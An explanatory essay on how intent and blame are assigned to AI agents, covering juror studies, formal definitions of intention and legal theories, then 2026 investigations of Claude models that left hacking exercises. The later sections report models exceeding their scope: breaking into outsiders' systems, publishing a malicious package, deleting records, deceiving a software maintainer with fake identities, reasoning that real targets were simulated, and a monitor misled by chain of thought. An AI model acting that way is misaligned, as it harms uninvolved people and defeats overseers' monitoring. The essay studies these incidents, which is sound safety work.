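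The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. If they had regarded the AI as the company's employee or product, they could have moved the AI's whole share to the company. But in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, they moved a noticeable part of that share to the user, the victim or both.

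Much of this could be rescaling, because the remaining shares have to grow to reach 100%. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three jurors who started with the same division of blame.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second division, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second division, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
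| Second division, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

When the jurors divided the fault again without the AI, juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company, and juror B increased every remaining share in proportion. Juror C gave the company less than before, although nothing about its conduct had changed. In 26 of 95 judgments, the user or the victim ended up with noticeably more than a proportional increase would have given them. Some jurors may simply have changed their minds, which the study couldn't rule out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included both times. Everyone in the sample also had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most juries.

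Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, juror C's second division would reduce compensation for a $100,000 loss by another $15,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims recover everything they are owed from any company or user who deployed or used the AI carelessly. This would help when the blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

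## Formal and legal tests of an agent's intent

In most of these experiments, people judged intent or fault after reading a short story. Computer scientists and lawyers have proposed tests that don't rely on an observer's impression. The computer scientists compare what an agent did with what it would or could have done in other circumstances, while the lawyers ask when a court should treat a harm as intended, regardless of what happened inside the machine.

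### What the agent would have done otherwise

Suppose the agent in the disk-space example could have gotten the 400 gigabytes it needed without touching the folder. If it would then have left the folder alone, it deleted the folder to free space. Now suppose the company would have lost its backups anyway. If the agent would still have deleted the folder, it did not delete the folder to cause that loss.

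*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent that assigns probabilities to states of the world and values to outcomes, and is assumed to pick the action with the highest expected value. To test whether the agent intended to affect some result, an analyst holds that result fixed at what the chosen action would produce, then asks whether an alternative action would be at least as good for the agent as the chosen one. If so, the result was the agent's reason for acting.

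For example, suppose the agent values the free space at 10 points and subtracts 1 point for the effort of deleting the folder. It also mildly prefers to keep the backups, so it subtracts 3 points for losing them. Deleting is then worth 6 points, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table gives the value of doing nothing when the analyst fixes each result.

| Result fixed in advance | Value of doing nothing | At least as good as deleting? |
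|---|---|---|
| Space is free | 10 | Yes |
| Backups are lost | −3 | No |
| Both | 7 | Yes, but fixing the space alone is enough |

The agent intended to free the space. It knew it would lose the backups but did not intend to. The last row shows why the definition also requires the smallest set of results that makes the alternative good enough. Without that rule, any side effect could count as intended if it were grouped with the real goal.

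The test still has to consider sets of results, because an agent can have two reasons that are each sufficient. If the agent valued free space at 5 points and destroying the backups at another 5, deleting the folder would be worth 9. If only one of those results were guaranteed whatever the agent did, doing nothing would be worth 5, so the agent would still delete the folder. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is more than deleting, so the agent intended both.

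*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In its version, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

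Ward and colleagues also correct an odd result of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which says that an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible, among the results it is trying to affect. Suppose a video app tries to maximise viewing time, and its user sometimes falls asleep with it running. The app scores highest when the user is asleep, so under this definition it intends the viewing that happens during sleep, even though it can't influence that viewing. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent's decision caused it, according to the agent's own model of the world.

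### Choices the analyst has to make

The answer depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intends both results. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but pleases his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way. If the disk-space agent could have deleted an equally large folder of old logs, the need for space would not explain why it chose the backups. An investigator would have to look for another reason, such as the order in which the folders appeared.

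Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on how the analyst divides up the events. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will reach five people unless it hits a man on the loop and stops. If the analyst's model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, whereas if it treats them as one event, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way.

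The problem of closeness arises here too. An analyst who lists "space freed" and "backups lost" as separate outcomes will find that the loss was unintended, while one who lists only "folder destroyed" will find that the agent intended to destroy the folder. The mathematics makes this choice of description explicit but does not determine which description is right.

### Watching what the agent changes

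Nobody can look up a language model's values and beliefs, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition of intent that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, that is evidence that the agent had been acting to bring about the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an ideal agent, one that always chooses the best policy under any change to its environment and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

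One of their examples is an AI trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the AI, it carried on to the end anyway. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although anyone watching training would probably have said it was trying to get the coin.

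Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. This suggests that the model intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it refused once the user claimed to know how. More likely, the model recognized what the text was from the added sentence, or the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

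A tester could easily make the same mistake with the disk-space agent. To guarantee the loss, the tester might add a note saying, "The backups in this folder are already corrupted." An agent that had not realised the folder held backups might now stop and ask the engineer, and the test would wrongly suggest that the agent had wanted to destroy them. A better test would corrupt the files without telling the agent anything new. Investigators who re-run recorded episodes with changed evidence face the same difficulty.

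The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues say that the definition suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent, and they leave open how far language models behave like one.

### Comparing the agent with its best and worst options

Another approach measures how close an agent came to making the harm as likely as it could. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, uses three probabilities of reaching the harmful result from a given situation. Pmax is the probability under the available policy most likely to cause the harm, Pmin is the probability under the policy least likely to cause it, and Pagent is the probability under the agent's own policy. Two quantities follow:

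agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (Pagent − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

Agency measures how much the agent could affect the result. The intention quotient runs from 0, for an agent that did as much as possible to avoid the harm, to 1, for an agent that did as much as possible to cause it. In his experiments, Cano Córdoba requires agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. If that is met, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and says they should depend on the standard of proof.

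The table applies the formulas to invented figures for the moment before the disk-space agent chooses a folder.

| Situation | Pmin | Pagent | Pmax | Agency | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent nearly always deletes the backups | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Intentional |
| It usually checks the folder and leaves it alone | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Non-intentional |
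| It deletes them about half the time | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Not enough evidence |
| The disk is failing and will probably destroy them anyway | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.88 | Not enough evidence |

In the last row, the agent behaves almost as destructively as it can, but even the most careful agent would probably have lost the backups. Its choices could change the probability of that loss by only eight percentage points, so the high quotient is weak evidence of intent.

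For a sequence of situations, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, giving more weight to situations where the agent had more influence. If the evidence is still too weak, he generates similar scenarios and includes them in the average. He demonstrates this with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, which was too low for a verdict. He then varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour. The verdict was correct, because he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian when it could.

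A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver, which ignored the pedestrian completely, stayed at about 0.53 even after 100 scenarios and never received a verdict. Cano Córdoba suggests that middling scores can indicate recklessness or negligence. That works for the car because ignoring a pedestrian only sometimes leads to a collision. It would fail for an agent that frees disk space by always deleting the largest folder. If that folder holds the backups, the agent will score close to 1 even though it is indifferent to them. The first row of the table fits this agent as well as one that intends to delete the backups.

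Similar scenarios could separate the two. If the backups were in a small folder, the agent that wanted only space would leave them alone, and its quotient would fall. But the method generates these scenarios only when the original evidence is too weak for a verdict. The evidence in the first row is strong enough, so the analysis would stop at "intentional". Investigators could avoid this by always testing a few variations, but the average would then depend on the mix of scenarios they chose. With equal agency throughout, one scenario scoring 0.90 and one scoring 0 average 0.45, which gives no verdict. Adding two more that score 0 lowers the average to 0.225, which counts as non-intentional.

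Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the method has no access to an agent's beliefs. A car that misreads "30" on speed signs as "80" would seem to be speeding intentionally in slow areas. He argues that the result is still useful because other road users face the same danger either way. The method also needs a model of everything relevant in the environment. Building one is feasible for a simulated street but much harder for an agent with access to a company's servers.

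### Harms the agent foresaw

A test that clears the agent of intending a foreseen loss can look too lenient to a lawyer. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft. The passengers' deaths don't help him get the money, so under the counterfactual test he didn't intend them. A British court can still convict him of murder, because the law recognises oblique intent, which covers the near-certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, uses this example in extending formal definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's to cover oblique intent.

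Ashton judges how certain a side effect is by assuming that the plan succeeds. A bomb meant to destroy a plane will probably fail to explode, but if it destroys the plane, the passengers will almost certainly die. Similarly, an agent that knows what is in the backup folder isn't excused by the fact that its delete command would probably have been refused.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), also by Ashton, says that oblique intent roughly matches "knowingly" in the *Model Penal Code*. It argues that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as side effects than as aims. If so, a test of direct intent alone will miss the most common kind of case. But *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022) argues that an analyst must know an algorithm's intent or purpose before calling a result a side effect.

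### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never needed to find intent inside a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man said he had been joking when he agreed in writing to sell his farm. The court held him to the deal because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or combining what several employees knew. In tort law, a person who knows that harm is substantially certain can count as intending it.

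On this view, intent is a tool for deciding who is bound by an agreement, who deserves punishment and who should pay for harm. The useful question about an AI agent is whether treating its conduct as intentional would serve one of those purposes. Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

- how far the agent chose its own steps;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
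- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting was.

They tested two of these factors. In the first experiment, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and denied permissions. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents proposed terms that nobody had given them and misled each other, for example by inventing limits on their budgets.

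These results show that agents can pursue goals persistently and deceive without being told to, but they are less informative about side effects. If the disk-space agent tries three ways of deleting the folder, its persistence doesn't show that it intended to lose the backups. The last three factors are reasons for holding someone responsible and don't concern the agent's aims, so a court could call an agent's conduct intentional without anyone having shown what it was trying to do.

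Gervais and Nay would probably accept this, because they want responsibility to fall on people. They argue that a company that gives an agent a broad task should bear the risk of how the agent carries it out, as an employer does with an employee. In their view, an agent's actions can make its owner liable without giving the agent rights or making it a legal person. They also reject criminal guilt for AI systems, because punishing a machine has no moral meaning. Instead, a prosecutor could ask whether the people who released the agent consciously ignored a serious risk. As evidence about agents' behaviour accumulates, those people will find it harder to say they didn't know.

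### Liability without intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They argue that if liability required intent, a company could escape it by giving a person's job to a machine. They would instead hold the people and companies behind AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care in designing, training and using it, so that nobody owes a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a person.

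Their main argument is based on the reasons for considering a person's state of mind in law. American law makes it hard to punish speech without proof of a guilty state of mind, partly because fear of punishment might stop people from saying things they have a right to say. An AI system has no such fear and no political liberty to protect, so the usual reason for tolerating some harm in exchange for freedom doesn't apply to it.

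Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would instead treat the model as a potentially defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such statements. A human user who published the list would still face the ordinary rules, because people have intentions.

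Where a legal rule requires intent, Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This goes further than the established rule, which treats people as intending harms they know are substantially certain. A consequence can be foreseeable even if the agent didn't foresee it, so the presumption could cover an agent that deleted backups to free disk space without recognising what they were. The presumption may be a reasonable way to make companies pay for damage, but as a description of the agent it would fail to distinguish between wanting the loss, knowing about it and missing the signs.

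Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of writers who deny that machines can have intentions and so underestimate how freely the law assigns intent. The criticism is only partly fair, because Ayres and Balkin also propose assigning intent. Both pairs want to hold people responsible for what AI agents do without making the agents legal persons. They differ mainly over how much the agent's own pursuit of a goal should matter. If an agent searched for a second copy of the backups and deleted that as well, Gervais and Nay would count its persistence as a reason to treat the deletion as intentional. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers and users had taken reasonable care to prevent the deletion.

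### Where the tests part from ordinary judgment

The case of the chairman who doesn't care about the environment shows how far these tests are from the everyday use of "intentionally". He would start the profitable programme whether or not it affected the environment, so he fails the counterfactual test for both the harm and the help. The thesis's measure gives the opposite answer in both versions. If he can only start the programme or refuse it, starting it makes either result as likely as possible, so his quotient is 1.

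| Test | Programme harms the environment | Programme helps the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual definition | Not intended | Not intended |
| Near-certain side effect that he foresaw | Yes | Yes |
| Intention quotient | 1 | 1 |
| Participants who said "intentionally" in Knobe's experiment | 82% | 23% |

None of the tests produces the side-effect asymmetry, because none of them depends on whether the result is good or bad. The counterfactual definition is closest to people's answers when researchers ask about the chairman's "intention", or let them choose "knowingly" instead of "intentionally".

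Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do build an asymmetry into their theory, but they put it in blame and praise. They measure blame by how much more likely the action made the bad result than an alternative would have, with a discount if the alternative was costly:

degree of blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The larger N is, the less the cost matters. The degree of blame is the highest score across the alternatives. Suppose deleting the folder makes the loss certain, while asking the engineer first would cut the probability to 0.1 at an extra cost of 2 points. With N at 10, the agent's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, even though it did not intend the loss. The analyst can also use the probabilities the agent should have known, so an agent that ignored the folder's label can't avoid blame through ignorance.

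Praise works differently, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give none for results the agent did not intend. On their theory, the chairman has the same intentions in both cases. He deserves no praise for the help, but he deserves some blame for the harm unless refusing the profit would have been too costly. Knobe's participants also gave much more blame than praise, but most of them called the harm intentional.

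## Investigations of real incidents: harmful aims, recklessness or unclear instructions

The formal tests compare an agent's behavior across situations that an analyst controls. In 2026, investigators came close to doing this with AI agents that had broken into real computer systems. They had full records of what the agents did and wrote, and could restart the same models partway through with different evidence.

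### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to get a piece of secret information, the flag, from a machine that the testers have set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a model left such an exercise and entered systems belonging to outsiders:

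- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into the systems of companies whose network addresses were close to its target's.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloading and deleting user records.
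- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and couldn't. It then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

The same outside partner had built all the exercises. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the flag.

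When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures. In their chains of thought, the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In this account, the models had made an honest mistake, and the main fault lay in the test set-up.

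By 9 September the company had changed its mind and reported biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It regretted its strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had made them because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It still found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

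Anthropic uses "recklessness" more broadly than the *Model Penal Code*, which requires awareness of the risk, so the company's verdict does not establish whether each model recognised the risk.

Anthropic was also judging its own products. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate from that investigation and is based solely on the company's August risk report.

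### What the models made of the open internet

Mythos 5 recognised that its exercise was artificial and kept treating everything as artificial after it reached the real internet. It planned to publish a malicious package that the fictional target would install. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, and it would have hurt nobody on a simulated internet. Outsiders also installed the package, which was a side effect because the plan only needed the target to install it. The model chose to enter the security company's database as a further step in trying to solve the exercise.

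At one point, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

To check whether the evidence supported that confidence, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias, but some of it may be reasonable. The original model had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, while the copies saw each output without that context. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether the output was real, whereas the original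 model did not address that question in 27% of its actions.

The model's answers over time are better evidence of bias. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after the software later condensed the record to save space. Condensing the record didn't change whether the systems were real, so the model's accumulated reasoning had probably helped keep the share low.

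The internal research model took more care. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model reached the public internet. It wrote at length about whether this internet was real and ran tests to find out. Some results looked artificial, such as implausibly fast replies. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that neighbouring machines were targets set up for other competitors. It attacked several of them, then saw the name of a company it recognised, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

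This model was also biased in how it read the evidence, though less than Mythos 5. A separate copy judged that 66% of the evidence from its tests pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model decided 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After about 1,800 actions against the intended target, it found the real company's website and wrote that the site and its users were real. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site could be reached from the exercise network. When Anthropic interrupted the attack to ask, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Three other runs of the exercise also ended in an attack on the same company.

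### Changing the evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what the models' actions depended on. This means re-running a model from a point in the record, often after changing some of the evidence. Another AI model then graded what the re-run model did. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Change to the record | What the grader counted | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
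| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet is real | Acted outside the exercise | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the scope as the latest message | Stopped | 0% | 90% |
| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped within 10 actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target is real | Stopped within 10 actions | 5.5% | 100% |
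| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record for the real business | Acted against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | Acted against the company | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Acted against the company | 69% | 0% |

The added signs of reality raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but it was just as likely to carry on. In one re-run, it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". Saying that a target might be real is weaker than believing that it is, but a person who goes ahead after acknowledging a serious chance of harming strangers is a standard example of recklessness.

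When Anthropic re-ran the scenario with an added line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these re-runs, it instead looked for a simulated way to upload the package, which an agent that wanted to compromise real machines would have no reason to do.

The internal model stopped when it recognised a real company, but that decision looks less reassuring after resampling. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. It might have stopped later in the others. If every 10 actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, the chance of it stopping within 100 actions would be 43%. But if whatever kept it going through one set of 10 also kept it going through the next, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know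 which is closer to the truth.

The same model's original instructions did not say that it could quit. When Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target, and 40% of the time within 10 turns of the point where it had wondered whether the internet was real. This suggests that it attacked its neighbours because it had an impossible task and saw no other way to continue.

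Information about permission changed Opus 4.7's behavior, but more proof that the company was real did not, as expected of a model that already treated the company as real. The banner cut attempts to change data, scan the system or get past its login from about 21% of re-runs to 2%. Most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data.

Missing instructions do not seem to be the whole problem, because even a clear instruction became less effective as the model kept working. Anthropic tested this with a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. As the table shows, 90% of re-runs stopped when this message was the last thing the model read, compared with 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it and 40% when three turns did. The other two models showed the same pattern. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues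 a course of action because it has already started.

The experiment may exaggerate this, because Anthropic inserted the reminder into an existing record, and the turns that followed probably made it look as if the model had already ignored it. Still, none of the re-runs without a reminder stopped, so the instruction evidently did influence Mythos 5, though the model could lose track of it within a few steps.

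### The British test

In July 2026 Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had run hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

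UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose so that they could download tools, whereas the connection in Anthropic's tests was a mistake. It had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against people or manipulating anyone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the scope of the task. UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour but doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain it. In some runs, the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

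The deception was a means in the philosophical sense, not a side effect, although the institute's report calls it a "by-product" of pursuing the task. Mythos 5 created false reviewers so that the maintainer would accept the code, and it kept looking for ways to make the deception work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the hidden malware with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. This is goal-directed misbehaviour, meaning harm that an agent chooses as its goal or as a means to its goal, even though hurting the maintainer was not the final goal.

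The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Lying to a reviewer the model believed was simulated would be less serious, so the severity depends on whether it thought the maintainer was a real person.

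UK AISI introduced its study of this question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported it in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which misdescribed real people and systems. They then added as many as 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was an unrelated human and the internet was real.

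With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 re-runs. When asked separately, however, it answered more than half the time that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, even with only about four of the statements. Only a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" made much difference, and Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 re-runs with that section.

These results look worse than Anthropic's, where a single line stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package. But Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the institute put its statements in a summary of earlier work. The institute also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Both results make sense if Mythos 5 gives most weight to what it has just read, as the scope reminders suggest.

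Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of argument that they judged invalid, all given by models as reasons to think the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was synthetic, though it was 2026 at the time. The researchers saw no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 made invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks.

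Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that every other route was blocked, and that the designers must therefore control the maintainer's account. The researchers call this circular because it assumes that attacking the project was part of the exercise. But it deserves more sympathy than the other arguments on the list, because someone who trusts the designers to set a solvable task has some reason to think that the only apparent route is the intended one. The institute made this inference more tempting in runs where a faulty prompt suggested that nothing within scope would work.

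In a few answers, Mythos 5 relied on the maintainer not being on the task's list of exclusions. No list could include every stranger on the internet, so a model that treats everything unlisted as permitted will find gaps in almost any instructions.

### What each method can show

The chain of thought can reveal a plan to deceive, or show that a model considered a harm and went ahead. It is also the evidence that misled Anthropic in July, and it can mislead automated monitors in the same way. Anthropic ran a monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. When the company removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

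Omissions from a chain of thought are hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may not have noticed the risk, or it may have noticed without writing about it. The first would be negligence and the second recklessness, but the records could look identical.

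Follow-up questions can show whether a model is able to recognise a harm, but not that it did so while acting, because the question may have made it consider the harm for the first time. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one of the institute's comparisons, six of the seven models often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

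Some of the questions were also leading. Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it, whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, and what it should do if it could not identify a specific authorisation. Opus 4.7 conceded in every answer that the attack was not permitted. The internal model conceded at least some bias every time, after a question that described how it had favoured one side of the evidence. A model that tends to agree with criticism would give the same answers whatever had happened during the attack.

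Contradictions between answers are more informative. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases, saying that everything was certainly simulated, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read (27% against 13%). At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a fixed belief, although the contradictions don't show which ones are false.

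Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what the model reports. Anthropic used one that turns this activity into short written explanations. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, but at 44 of them the tool's explanation indicated that something was real. In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the tool's explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising.

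Anthropic calls these results inconclusive, partly because the tool can invent things. It also notes that the tool may only be describing the text, since a model arguing that its world is simulated is, in the ordinary sense, building a justification for continuing. Similarly, an explanation that a "real" payment page had loaded may mean only that the page looked genuine.

Resampling shows which evidence affects a model's actions, regardless of how the model explains those actions. It comes close to the behavioural definition of intent, but investigators usually change what the model is told, not whether the harm will happen anyway. They therefore learn more about what a model would do if it knew something than about what it is aiming for. A re-run also begins partway through an attack, so the model may just continue the actions already in the record.

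The re-runs also took place in simulations, which makes intent harder to judge because a model that describes its victims as simulated is correct. In separate simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, always after describing the systems or people as fake. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, again only after describing the environment as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because models have made the same claim about real victims.

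Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which the incidents give reason to doubt. Evidence that the model behaves differently when the evidence it is given changes seems more useful than either for judging intent, especially when two teams find this with different methods.

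### Separating the explanations

A harmful aim, recklessness and unclear scoping predict different responses to new information.

| New information | If harm is the agent's goal | If the agent is reckless | If only the scope was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| More signs, short of proof, that outsiders could be hurt | It carries on | It carries on | It checks or asks |
| Proof that outsiders will be hurt | It carries on | It may stop | It stops, unless it thinks they agreed |
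| A clear limit | It looks for a way round | It may stop, then drift back | It stops and stays stopped |
| Permission to abandon the task | It declines | It may accept | It accepts |

None of the three models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved as if harm were its goal. Mythos 5 gave up its original route once it learned for certain that the internet was real, the internal model quit when it could, and Opus 4.7 obeyed a note forbidding access. But an agent can deliberately do something harmful as a means to another goal, without wishing to cause harm. In the British test, Mythos 5 chose to deceive the maintainer, and all the models broke into other people's systems in pursuit of the flag.

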